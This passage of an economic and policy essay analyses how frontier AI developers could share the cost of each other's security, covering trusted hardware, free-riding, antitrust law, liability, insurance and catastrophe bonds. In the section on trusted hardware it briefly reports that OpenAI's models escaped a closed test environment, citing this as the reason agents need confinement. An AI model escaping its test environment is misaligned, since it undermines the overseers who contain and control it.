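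A and B need less than this, because A never has to see B's secrets, even after a deal. The hardware could release only the terms of the contract. A could still learn something from the price, since under an equal split a payment of 33 means that B's cost is high.

A may not want to use the hardware. An equal split would give A 9 on average, compared with 15 from a final offer of 6. But if B doesn't believe the offer is final, A can expect little more than 6, and the hardware becomes the better choice.

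Trusted hardware has flaws, so Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing a secret among several providers, so that a thief would need *k* of them to cooperate. Suppose each provider that cheats has a probability *p* of being detected, one detection exposes them all, and each then pays a penalty *C*. They gain nothing by stealing a secret worth up to

*kC* × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ] / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p* is 50% and *C* is 10, one provider can safely hold a secret worth 10, three can hold one worth 210, and five can hold one worth 1,550. If the secret is worth more than the providers can safely hold, the inventor reveals only part of it. B could likewise reveal its cost estimates but withhold its network plans. However, the calculation only covers thieves who fear the penalty, and a foreign intelligence service that wanted B's weights might be willing to pay the penalty for the providers.

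The agents may also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues limit the resulting losses by giving the buyer's agent a maximum budget and letting the seller's agent reject low offers. In one of their examples, where inventions are worth up to 1, the buyer still gains on average if payment errors are up to 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a budget limit. A could set its own agent's limit at 36, the most the upgrade is worth to it.

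The hardware can keep B's information secret, but it can't ensure that the information is accurate. An agent can examine a complete invention, but it can't examine all of B's security, which depends on thousands of machines and on how employees behave. B could therefore load an outdated network plan or an inflated estimate. An independent auditor would still have to collect the evidence, but could put the full report into the hardware, which would release only the contract terms. The agents would also need close confinement, because an agent that had read about B's weaknesses would know how to attack it, and OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment in July.

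Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a claim without revealing the data behind it, don't need trusted hardware. But the buyer learns only about the properties it thought to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who wants a forklift, receives proof that the product can lift 10,000 pounds, and gets an elephant. B could prove that every employee uses a hardware security key while a contractor keeps an unprotected copy of the weights. The proven fact can also help an attacker. For example, proof that B needs a month to repair its most serious flaws would be useful to an attacker even if it didn't name any of them.

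For a modest upgrade, A could avoid these problems by offering a price that doesn't depend on B's private information. If A offers 30, both kinds of B accept, so the upgrade always happens and A learns nothing about B's costs. A gains 9 less than it would from a final offer of 6, but B might not have believed that offer was final.

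## Keeping several developers in the agreement

When A and B are the only developers, there is no contract unless both sign, so neither can benefit without taking part. With three or more developers, the others can sign without the one that refuses, and their safeguards will still protect that developer.

A separate example with five identical developers shows how strong this temptation is. A breach costs the breached developer 1,000 and each of the other four 200. Each starts with a 20% chance of a breach, and lowering that chance by *r* costs 5,000*r*², as before. Acting alone, each developer lowers its chance of a breach by 10 percentage points and has an expected cost of 230. If all five sign, each also takes account of the 800 that its breach would cost the others, so it lowers the chance by 18 points and its expected cost falls to 198, a gain of 32.

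But a developer gains more by staying out while the other four sign. The four cut their chance of a breach from 10% to 4%, which saves the outsider 48 even though it spends nothing extra.

| Members | Chance of a breach at each member | Gain to each member | Gain to each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 6% | 8 | 24 | 72 |
| 4 | 4% | 18 | 48 | 120 |
| 5 | 2% | 32 | – | 160 |

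In a group of *k*, each member removes 2(*k* − 1) more points than it would alone. The extra safeguards cost it 2(*k* − 1)² more than they save on its own losses, so it would save that amount by leaving. But the remaining *k* − 1 members would then stop counting its losses and each remove two fewer points, which would cost the leaver 4(*k* − 1).

A member therefore stays only if 4(*k* − 1) is at least 2(*k* − 1)², which is true for groups of up to three. In a group of three, both sides equal 8, so the members are only just willing to stay. They gain 8 each and the two outsiders gain 24 each, for a total of 72 out of a possible 160. A larger spillover wouldn't make a larger group stable, because it raises what a member loses and what it saves by leaving in the same proportion. Having more developers wouldn't either, so if there were ten, still only three would sign.

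Payments among the members can't solve this. Each of the five would need a gain of at least 48 to stay in rather than be the outsider. That makes at least 240 in total, but the contract creates only 160.

### Ending the contract if anyone leaves

The developers could add a clause that cancels the contract if anyone leaves. A leaver would then give up 32 and get nothing, so all five would stay.

The other four may not go back to acting alone after one developer leaves. They would gain 18 each by signing a new contract among themselves, so their threat to cancel is hard to believe, like B's threat to buy no safeguards. A developer that expects them to sign again will leave.

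However, the new contract might not last either. A member of the group of four could raise its gain from 18 to 24 by leaving. With only three members left, the developer that left first would gain 24, less than the 32 it gave up. If the second departure came a year after the first, the first leaver would gain 16 more in that year than if it had stayed, and 8 less in every later year. Leaving first would then benefit only a developer that looked no more than three years ahead. But the four could prevent the second departure by signing a long binding contract, and the first leaver would then continue to gain 48 a year.

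The clause also gives every developer a veto. If four have agreed to terms and the fifth holds out, the four would together pay up to 56 for it to join, because each gains 32 with the fifth developer and 18 without. If they believed the clause really ruled out a contract of four, they would pay up to 128. The developers should therefore settle all the payments before anyone signs, and sign at the same time.

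### Taxes and subsidies run by a central body

A central body, such as an industry association, could instead tax some developers and pay others. Naghizadeh and Liu (2015), in *A Tale of Two Mechanisms*, ask whether such a scheme can meet three conditions in every security game:

- everyone invests the amount that minimises the group's combined cost
- nobody would do better by leaving while the others continue
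- the body doesn't need outside money

They prove that no tax-based scheme can guarantee all three, because nobody can exclude an outsider from the benefit of other people's security. In the five-developer example, the body would need 80 a year in outside funding to make everyone willing to stay.

In one of Naghizadeh and Liu's counterexamples, a hub's safeguards protect everybody, while each of the other users protects only itself and the hub. Hugging Face is in roughly the hub's position, because many developers download models from it. In the best plan, only the hub invests, and it needs a large payment to do so. But each of the other users loses little by leaving, since the hub will keep investing for the rest. With one of the loss functions that Naghizadeh and Liu suggest, the users aren't willing to pay enough once there are three of them, including the hub.

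The other counterexample approximates a weakest-link game. The closer the game is to a true weakest link, the larger the group has to be before the scheme fails. A developer that leaves the agreement and neglects its security in such a game lowers its own protection along with everyone else's, so it has less to gain by leaving. Free riding may therefore be a smaller problem for losses that come through regulation, which works somewhat like a weakest link.

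Naghizadeh and Liu compare two well-known schemes, one of which is the Pivotal mechanism, a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism. It charges each participant for any harm its presence causes the others, or pays it for any benefit. Everyone is willing to join, but the scheme may need outside money.

In the Externality mechanism, each participant proposes an investment level for every participant and a set of prices. The mechanism averages the proposed investments and calculates each participant's bill from prices that others proposed, so nobody can lower its own bill by naming a low price. In equilibrium, each participant pays for the others' safeguards according to how much it values one more unit of them. The payments always sum to zero, but some participants may prefer to leave.

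| | Pivotal mechanism | Externality mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Five identical developers | Each receives 56, so the body needs 280 from outside | Nobody pays anything, and each would leave to gain 48 instead of 32 |
| A and B | A pays 14 and B receives 34, so the body needs 20 from outside | A pays B 36, which is 2 more than the deal is worth to A |

A and B can still meet all three conditions with the ordinary payment of 24. The Externality formula fails for them because it sets a single price, which is too high for A.

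Naghizadeh and Liu find that both schemes can work when each user depends more on others' safeguards than on its own, provided that a user who leaves then has to invest for itself. The Pivotal mechanism can also work when users who rely on others pay the users whose safeguards matter most. But when all users depend mainly on their own safeguards, as the five developers do, neither scheme met both of the last two conditions. The schemes came closer as the users became less interdependent, but that is also when a contract is least useful.

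Naghizadeh and Liu expect that punishing leavers could satisfy all three conditions if the game is repeated, though they don't prove it. In the five-developer example, suppose a leaver gains 16 from a year of free protection before the others can respond. If the others then suspended the contract for a little over six months before readmitting the leaver, it would lose slightly more than 16. Each of the others would lose about 9 compared with continuing as a group of four, so the suspension would hurt them much less than cancelling the contract for good.

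### When everyone has to agree

A contract that needs every developer's signature is also harder to agree on if each developer alone knows what the contract is worth to it. Private information can prevent an efficient deal even between two parties, and a unanimity rule makes this worse as the group grows.

Suppose five developers are considering a joint audit of a supplier. If they split the cost equally, each would pay 8. The audit's value to each developer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Its total value would exceed its total cost 78% of the time, but each developer would agree to an equal split only 60% of the time, so all five would agree only 8% of the time. With ten developers each paying 8, the total value would exceed the total cost 86% of the time, but all ten would agree only 0.6% of the time.

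Charging developers more if they value the project more would help, but it would also give them a reason to understate that value. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that this problem has no general solution. If everyone must agree and the private values are independent of each other, the chance of an efficient agreement falls to zero as the group grows, under very mild conditions. In a large group, one developer's answer rarely changes the outcome, so a developer risks almost nothing by understating how much it values the project.

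This result is less discouraging for five or six frontier developers than for an industry with hundreds of firms. Their valuations also aren't independent, because many attackers threaten all of them. If four developers say an audit would be very valuable and a fifth in the same position says it is worthless, the others have reason to doubt the fifth. A contract could therefore link each developer's payment to what the others report.

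### Building the group from two-party deals

A group contract might be easier to maintain if it consisted of separate deals between pairs of developers. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan study a network in which each firm can remove the risks inside its own business, and can also pay to guard against each partner that hasn't done the same. If two partners both remove their own risks, neither has to guard against the other, and they can share the saving.

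Suppose it costs one developer 30 to secure its own systems and 8 to screen what it receives from a second developer. The second developer's costs are 10 and 20. If they act separately, each does both, and they spend 38 and 30. If both agree to secure their own systems, neither needs to screen the other, and together they save 28. If they split the savings equally, their costs fall to 24 and 16, so the second developer pays the first 6.

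If every firm has so much to lose that it would secure itself fully even without help, each pair in the network can use this rule. The result is the Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint cost according to what each member adds to every possible group. It is also stable, meaning no group of firms would pay less by leaving. In other cases, the Shapley value can be too hard to compute in practice. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan therefore propose a restricted version, the agreeable allocation, which firms can always carry out through deals with their direct partners.

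The agreeable allocation doesn't always exist. Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan show that, in networks where all firms have the same security costs, it exists exactly when there are no sufficiently dense clusters. This is a problem for frontier developers, because a breach at any one of them can affect all the others.

The stability result also depends on what outsiders believe. When firms can't see each other's security, the model assumes that each firm expects those it isn't cooperating with to be unprotected. A firm that leaves the agreement must then pay to guard against all the others, which discourages leaving. But a developer that sees four rivals announce a joint security contract won't assume that they are unprotected. When costs and precautions are public, Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan find that there may be no stable way to share the cost across the whole network. A developer's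 own precautions also can't prevent some of the harm that a rival's breach would cause, such as new regulation or competition from a stolen model.

### Benefits only members receive

Another way to keep developers in the agreement is to give members a benefit that outsiders can't get. In the five-developer example, a benefit worth 16 a year to each member would be enough to keep all five. Compensation under a responsible-party clause doesn't count towards the 16, because each member expects to pay out as much as it receives.

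Liu, Zafar and Au (2013), in *Rethinking FS-ISAC*, propose insurance as the benefit. FS-ISAC is an alliance through which financial firms share information about cyberattacks. It had more than 7,000 members in 2010, but sharing was voluntary and firms kept repeating mistakes that other members had made. In the paper's model, firms can free ride if membership is free or if the fee depends on a firm's size. If the fee depends on how much information a firm requests, firms may not share at all.

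Under their plan, members pay an insurance premium instead of a fee. The premium equals the members' average expected loss, and the alliance divides the money among firms that suffer a breach, in proportion to their losses. Small firms would pay more than they expect to lose, so large firms compensate them. Suppose a large firm expects to lose 10 a year and a small one 4. Before counting any savings from better information, both would pay a premium of 7, and the large firm would pay the small one 3. Each would then pay roughly its own expected loss.

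Liu and colleagues prefer this insurance plan to fining a firm for the harm its breach does to others, because the fine could be enormous and might discourage firms from joining. But the insurance pools losses, which weakens each firm's incentive to reduce risk. If the five developers pooled all their losses equally, each would remove only 3.6 percentage points of risk instead of the 10 it would remove alone. The claim that the plan leads to the socially optimal amount of information sharing is also too strong, because the two formulas behind it assume different levels of technology spending.

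The developers could keep insurance attractive by covering only members that pass an audit, and only for losses large enough to threaten their survival. They could also offer members a shared incident-response team or cheaper audits. Withholding warnings about new attacks from outsiders would be unwise, because a breach at an outsider hurts the members too. Each percentage point added to an outsider's chance of a breach costs four members a total of 8.

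### What US competition law allows

Benefits reserved for members can also harm competition. Project Glasswing, a consortium run by Anthropic, gives its members exclusive access to a powerful model to look for security flaws in critical infrastructure. *The “Safety” Cartel*, an article in the newsletter aicentral, describes an April 2026 analysis which argued that this arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade.

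Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts applying section 1 treat a bare agreement to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output as illegal whatever the reason for it. If a restriction is part of a legitimate joint project, courts weigh its benefits for competition against the harm. A joint slowdown in AI development could count as a limit on output. A court would view joint investment in safety research very differently, provided each company still decides its own timetable.

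The spending plan for A and B is closer to joint investment, since both remain free to set their prices and release dates. But A and B shouldn't rely on safety alone to justify the plan. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that a 1978 Supreme Court decision arguably prevents courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against harm to competition. A and B would do better to argue that customers get more secure products at a lower cost.

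US officials have signalled that ordinary security cooperation is acceptable. In 2014, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Their statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development. In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was working with Anthropic and Google on safety and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said the same day that he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

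Officials' approval would not protect the developers from private lawsuits. Later that month, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Even a promise to pause if rivals verifiably do the same raises antitrust problems, according to an article in Lawfare.

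Companies also lost some guidance in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew guidelines from 2000 that described "safety zones" for joint projects between competitors. In February 2026, the agencies opened an inquiry into what new guidance should contain (DLA Piper, 2026). The International Center for Law & Economics asked them to restore the old protection for companies with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to add protection for joint research at up to 25%. Neither would help the leading AI developers much, because their combined share of most markets they compete in is probably well above both limits.

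Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. For A and B, requesting one before signing looks like the most practical step. The letter wouldn't bind a court, but a judge might find it persuasive.

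Congress could go further by passing a bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026, which would let developers share threat information and assistance against risks such as model theft. Developers would have to notify the Department of Justice in writing before any coordinated action, and would bear the burden of proof (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). "Assistance" might include lending engineers to a rival, but is less likely to include compensation for a breach. The bill would also cover limited delays or restrictions, according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Earlier in the year, senators had tried to add a narrow antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026).

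Supporters of the bill make the spillover argument. One, quoted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), says the worst security threats "won't be contained to a single company". Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that the bill would help stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate cooperation. Schnabel also endorsed the bill in Banks's press release. It is hard to tell how much cooperation the law deters, because a developer that doesn't want to pay for a rival's security can use antitrust risk as an excuse.

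### EU law, and terms to avoid

Developers that sell in Europe also have to comply with EU law, wherever they sign the contract. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, but allows those that meet four conditions. They must produce real improvements, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies.

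A separate EU exemption covers joint research and development by competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%. It could protect smaller developers' joint research into new safeguards. It wouldn't obviously cover A paying for guards and software at B, or either compensating the other after a breach, so those terms would have to meet the four conditions if they restrict competition. A and B have a good argument that a payment meets the necessity condition, because without one they would get only about 12.8 of the possible gain of 20.

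No court appears to have ruled on a contract like theirs, in the US or the EU. The ratings below are therefore estimates.

| Term | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical details of attacks | Low | The developers don't need to reveal prices or plans |
| Joint security research, or an audit of a shared supplier | Low to moderate | They still compete on their products, but the audit report could reveal too much |
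| A payment for named safeguards at a rival | Moderate | It is easier to defend if it doesn't depend on the rival's prices, sales or products |
| A fixed sum as compensation for a breach | Moderate | The developers don't have to exchange sales figures after each breach |
| Handing over profits from customers who leave a breached rival | High | It removes the reason to compete for those customers |
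| An upper limit on spending on safeguards | High | It is an agreement to compete less on safety |
| Joint release dates, or limits on computing power for training | High | It looks like an agreement to limit output |
| Denying outsiders essential security fixes | High | It could drive competitors out of the market |

Even a legitimate contract can expose one developer's sensitive information to the other, because estimating what a breach at B would cost A requires looking at A's customers, prices and plans. An independent adviser should make the estimate and give B only the final figure. The adviser could also check that the spending plan doesn't leave either developer less secure than it would be without the contract.

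### Developers that won't join

Some developers would refuse to join even if the lawyers approved. An open-weight developer publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, so it has no use for a clause about stolen weights. It also can't control how people use a model after release, so promising to compensate rivals for misuse would be a large risk. But members that download its files still have a reason to care about its security.

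Members could pay an outsider to improve its security without asking it to join. Suppose three of the five developers have signed and the other two never will. For 18 a year, the members could persuade each outsider to cut its chance of a breach from 10% to 4%. Each member's gain would rise from 8 to 20, and the total gain would rise from 72 to 132, not far below the 160 if everyone joined.

The members should make this offer only to developers that clearly won't join. If a member expected the same offer after leaving, it would gain 24 as an outsider but only 20 as a member, so the group of three would break up. Paying outsiders also requires a way to check their work. The members could avoid inspections by paying a bonus for every year without a breach, but the bonus would have to be 600 to have the same effect. On average, they would pay each outsider 576 a year for an improvement worth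 36 to them.

Inspection is harder still when the outsider is in a country whose government doesn't trust the members' governments. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a plan for slowing AI development that leaves non-democratic countries until last. Holland & Knight notes that including them would require international inspections and ways to verify compliance. Export controls might also stop a US developer from giving security technology to a foreign rival.

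Staying out of the agreement can also give a developer a competitive advantage. If all five developers signed, each would spend 162 a year on safeguards. A developer that stayed out would spend 50, and could use the difference to cut its prices or train a larger model. Members that compete closely with an outsider may therefore want to spend less on safeguards than the amount calculated for the group alone.

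Some developers outside the agreement might attack its members. A developer that works closely with a hostile government, for example, might receive a member's model weights if that government stole them. Paying for that developer's safeguards wouldn't reduce this threat, so the members should spend the money on their own defences.

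## Accounting for harm to people outside the contract

The contract minimises the combined cost to A and B, so it leaves out everyone else's losses. Suppose each breach also causes 500 of harm to outsiders, for example because thieves use a stolen model to attack hospitals. A breach at A then costs society 1,700 and a breach at B costs it 1,500. The social optimum is therefore *a* = 0.17 and *b* = 0.15, compared with 0.12 and 0.10 under the contract.

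| | Spending alone | Contract | Social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at A | 10% | 8% | 3% |
| Chance of a breach at B | 16% | 10% | 5% |
| Developers' combined cost | 338 | 318 | 343 |
| Expected harm to outsiders | 130 | 90 | 40 |
| Total cost | 468 | 408 | 383 |
| Cost of underspending | 85 | 25 | 0 |

Underspending costs society 85 a year without a contract and 25 with one. The contract therefore saves 60 a year, of which the developers receive 20 and outsiders receive 40, although nobody represented outsiders in the talks.

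A and B have no reason to go further, because moving to the social optimum would cost them another 25 and leave them 5 worse off than if they had never signed. The move would save outsiders 50, so a government could pay the developers 30 to make it and everyone would gain. But the government would be paying two companies to endanger the public less, and other developers might neglect their own security in the hope of a similar offer.

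The contract eliminates a smaller share of the cost of underspending when breaches do more harm to outsiders. If each breach did 5,000 of harm, the best plan for society would be to remove the risk at both developers entirely, at a cost of 400. A and B would still reduce their breach chances only to 8% and 10%. Their contract would eliminate 34% of the cost of underspending, compared with 71% when the harm is 500.

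Some contracts make outsiders worse off. If B profits from a breach at A, the pair gains 2 by cutting A's safeguards, but outsiders lose 10. The pool for developers whose safeguards redirect attacks also harms outsiders. It saves the two developers 16 in total but raises each one's chance of a breach from 14% to 16.4%. If each breach does outsiders 500 of harm, their expected loss rises by 24.

### Making developers liable

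If the law made a developer pay outsiders the full 500 after a breach, the developer would count that harm like any other loss. Under strict liability, it would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. The table shows what underspending would then cost society, assuming A and B can pay and have no claims against each other outside the contract.

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| No liability to outsiders | 85 | 25 |
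| Strict liability to outsiders | 20 | 0 |

Liability alone gives *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.09, because each developer still ignores the loss its breach causes the other. The contract makes each developer take that loss into account, and is still worth 20 to the pair after a government introduces liability.

Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. This would work just as well if courts knew that reasonable care meant *a* = 0.17. In practice, courts tend to compare a company with the best practice in its industry, as Trout points out in the 2025 article on insurance. If that practice is to remove ten percentage points of risk, A can do the same and owe nothing. A and B might also keep their spending plan modest, since a court could treat the safeguards they agree on as the new standard. Trout similarly worries that a monopoly insurer might avoid paying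 for safety research that raised the standard for all its customers.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes strict liability for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The liability would be exclusive, so victims could claim only from the developer and not from its suppliers or customers. This would reduce litigation and make the risk easier to insure, but a company that deployed the model recklessly would face less risk of liability. Trout accepts that companies deploying models can prevent some harm, and expects their role to shrink as models become more autonomous.

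Trout would also cap the liability. Because a cap weakens incentives in the same way as bankruptcy, he would set it well above what developers could pay and require them to insure up to it. He thinks that raising the cap far beyond $200 billion would make developers do less business but not take more care. This is a guess, since nobody has tested liability on this scale.

### When a developer can't pay

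Suppose again that B can bear only 700. After a breach, it would lose 400 itself, owe outsiders 500 and owe A 600 under the responsible-party clause. The total of 1,500 is more than B can bear, so *b* is 0.07 as before.

The clause does not improve security here, because without it B would still face a loss of 900, more than it can bear, and *b* would still be 0.07. The clause only changes who gets B's money. Outsiders would receive 300 of the 500 they are owed without the clause, but only 136 if they had to share that 300 with A in proportion to the size of each claim. The contract should therefore place A's claim behind those of outsiders. If A wants B to be more careful, it has to pay for safeguards that it can check.

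Friedman considers the same problem on a much larger scale. Hurricane Katrina caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and an AI system used to attack infrastructure might cause more. Under his proposal for shared residual liability, the other frontier developers would have to pay whatever the responsible one couldn't. He models it on the funds that US states use to pay policyholders when an insurer fails.

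Under this rule, A would pay outsiders the 200 that B can't. B's incentive doesn't change, because it still loses only 700. But a breach at B now costs the pair 1,500, the same as it costs society. If A can check B's safeguards, the pair minimises its cost at *b* = 0.15, compared with 0.13 if outsiders bear the 200. If A can't check them, *b* stays at 0.07, and the law compensates victims but doesn't prevent any more breaches.

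Friedman answers the charge of moral hazard by arguing that, under his preferred trigger, the other developers pay only after the responsible developer has run out of money, so that developer has as much to lose as before. Some moral hazard remains because a developer can't lose more than it has, but that is already true today, and victims bear the remaining cost. The contract would move that cost to rival developers, which understand the technology and have a reason to object.

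The argument is sound, but each rival has less reason to object as the group grows. If five rivals split the 200, a one-point cut in B's chance of a breach is worth 0.4 to each. None would pay much to inspect B, though together they would pay up to 2. Shared liability therefore needs a joint inspector, which either the rivals or the law would have to create.

Friedman would divide the excess according to how risky each developer is, using a formula based on figures such as computing power, number of parameters and revenue from AI. These figures are easy to check, but they mostly measure size. A developer could reduce its share by training a smaller model, but not by doubling its spending on safeguards. The formula might discourage some risky activity, but it wouldn't reward care unless it also included the results of inspections.

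Waiting until a developer runs out of money is also risky because, as Friedman notes, its failure could interrupt important safety work or let a less scrupulous company buy its assets. He suggests alternatives, including a fixed dollar threshold, a percentage of what the developer could pay, and a decision by a public authority. Each would bring in the rivals' money earlier, leaving the responsible developer with less to lose, so he would add penalties such as restricted access to government grants.

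### Compulsory insurance

Suppose the law made B insure the 800 it can't bear. An insurer that could see B's safeguards would cut the premium by 8 for each percentage point of risk that B removed. B would then gain 15 per point, 7 from lower losses of its own and 8 from the lower premium, and would choose *b* = 0.15. If the insurer charged everyone the same premium, *b* would stay at 0.07.

A premium may also affect developers that underestimate their risk. Trout argued in 2024 that the most successful developers are probably those that worry too little, and that a premium replaces a vague future loss with a definite bill now.

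*Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three tiers of insurance. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses that fall short of catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure the largest losses. The middle tier looks misplaced, because recurring losses are the ones developers can best afford to bear themselves. Pooling them would also waste the clearest evidence of which developers are careless.

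In the top tier, taxpayers bear each additional dollar of harm. They can't observe how careful developers are, though their government might be able to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the government could give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce. Insurers could then charge more for a model that was unusually good at helping attackers. But they would learn little from a capability score about how well the developer guards the model's weights.

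Trout's 2025 article collects mixed evidence on whether insurers make their customers safer. (He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has an interest in the answer.) Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have increased it, or at best reduced it slightly, while insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have made companies safer. American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount were already safer drivers, and became 30% safer still.

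He also describes several ways insurers fail. They can reduce what a customer owes without reducing the harm the customer causes, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who hide damaging information after an attack. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a cheaper competitor. When a risk is new, insurers often sell small policies and use the resulting claims to decide what to charge. This is sensible for minor chatbot errors but useless for a catastrophe that might happen once.

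Trout therefore expects little from a law that requires many companies to buy about $100 million of cover each. Insurers would exclude catastrophes if they could, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries that had no reason to challenge them. He would require only a few frontier developers to buy cover, of at least $2 billion each, and would ban exclusions for the worst risks and the use of such subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell policies that large, so he would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If they didn't, the government would force insurers to form an association that jointly covered the developers at a higher price.

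A mutual has access to its members' engineers, which helps it observe how careful its members are. But like the New England factory mutuals, it would need the power to inspect members and charge careless ones more, and competing developers may not want to give it that power.

### Pools and catastrophe bonds

*When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes pools modelled on the P&I clubs, the shipowners' mutual insurers. Finance, healthcare and human resources would each have a separate pool, and companies that sell or use AI in those sectors would have to join once they passed a certain size, such as 10,000 hiring decisions a year. Compulsory membership avoids the instability of voluntary groups. Contributions would depend on how widely a company used AI and on its safety practices, such as audits and human oversight.

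Victims would claim from the pool without proving that anyone was at fault. The pool would then recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the harm. Unlike a lawsuit, this separates compensating victims from determining fault, so victims get paid quickly while the pool's experts work out who was careless. If the experts can't prove a member's carelessness, the other members bear the loss.

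Afroze overstates the case by suggesting that mutuals avoid moral hazard because everyone pays for a large loss. Sharing losses causes moral hazard, and the contributions and the recovery of money have to counteract it. Afroze's pools are also designed for harms such as discriminatory hiring, and a theft of frontier weights doesn't belong to any of their three industries. Each pool would cover claims of up to $50 million, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would cover anything above that.

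Developers could also pay investors to take the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes doing this with catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors would put money into a separate company that holds it as collateral, and the developer would pay them a yearly fee. If a specified disaster happened, the collateral would be used to pay for the damage and the investors would lose it.

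The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and demand four to six times that amount on top because the risk is so uncertain. The fee would then be 10% to 14% of the collateral. Five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The higher figure is only 2.5% of the $20 billion that Trout took as the maximum insurers could cover for one company.

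Investors can't observe a developer's care, so the fee would include a surcharge based on an independent index of safety practices. If the index showed that a developer had halved its risk, and investors still demanded the same multiple of expected losses, the annual fee on $500 million of collateral would fall by between $25 million and $35 million, while expected losses would fall by only $5 million. The incentive to score well on the index could therefore be very strong, but a developer might spend heavily on passing audits and neglect risks that the auditors had missed.

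The bond also needs a clear trigger. A trigger based on court judgments is accurate but slow, while one based on measurable events is faster but may not match the harm. Using total losses across the industry avoids arguments over who was responsible, but AI Frontiers acknowledges that it could give each developer less reason to be careful. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) identifies the lack of a suitable measure as the main obstacle to such bonds. It also notes that a government backstop could cover the largest losses but has little political support, because no AI disaster has yet forced a decision.

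A disaster would probably also cut the value of AI companies. AI Frontiers raises this as a problem for investors, but it is a bigger problem for Friedman's plan, because the rivals would owe the most just when they found it hardest to raise money. Collateral that investors have already paid in doesn't have this weakness.

| Proposal | Who bears an extra dollar of harm | Who has to judge developers' care |
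|---|---|---|
| Friedman's shared liability | The responsible developer until its money runs out, then its rivals | The rivals, or a joint inspector |
| Trout's capped liability | The insurer up to the cap, then victims or the government | The insurer's engineers |
| Three-tier insurance | Insurers, the pool or taxpayers, depending on the size of the loss | Insurers and officials |
| Afroze's mutual pools | All members, unless the pool can prove negligence | The pool's staff |
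| Catastrophe bonds | Investors until the collateral runs out, then the developer or its victims | The people who compile the index |

### Nuclear plants, ships and clearing houses

Many of these proposals borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on liability for nuclear accidents. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but acknowledges that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

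Each site with a large reactor must have $500 million of private insurance. If an accident does more harm than that, the owners of all large reactors share the excess by paying retrospective premiums, which are due only after an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* limits these premiums to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, and to $24.714 million in any one year, so an owner could take more than six years to pay in full. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, 95 reactors take part, so the premiums could total about $15 billion. If that isn't enough, owners may owe up to 5% more, and Congress then decides whether to provide further relief.

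Owners pay an equal share of the second layer for each large reactor, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains, so the owner of the reactor that had the accident pays about one cent of each extra dollar in that layer. The premiums make money available to victims, but they give an owner very little extra reason to prevent an accident at its own plant, far less than the risk of losing the plant does.

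They give owners even less reason to inspect each other individually. Suppose a reactor had a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that used up the whole second layer. Halving that chance would save the owners of the other 94 reactors about $7,900 a year per reactor. Together they would save about $740,000 a year, enough to make some joint inspection worthwhile.

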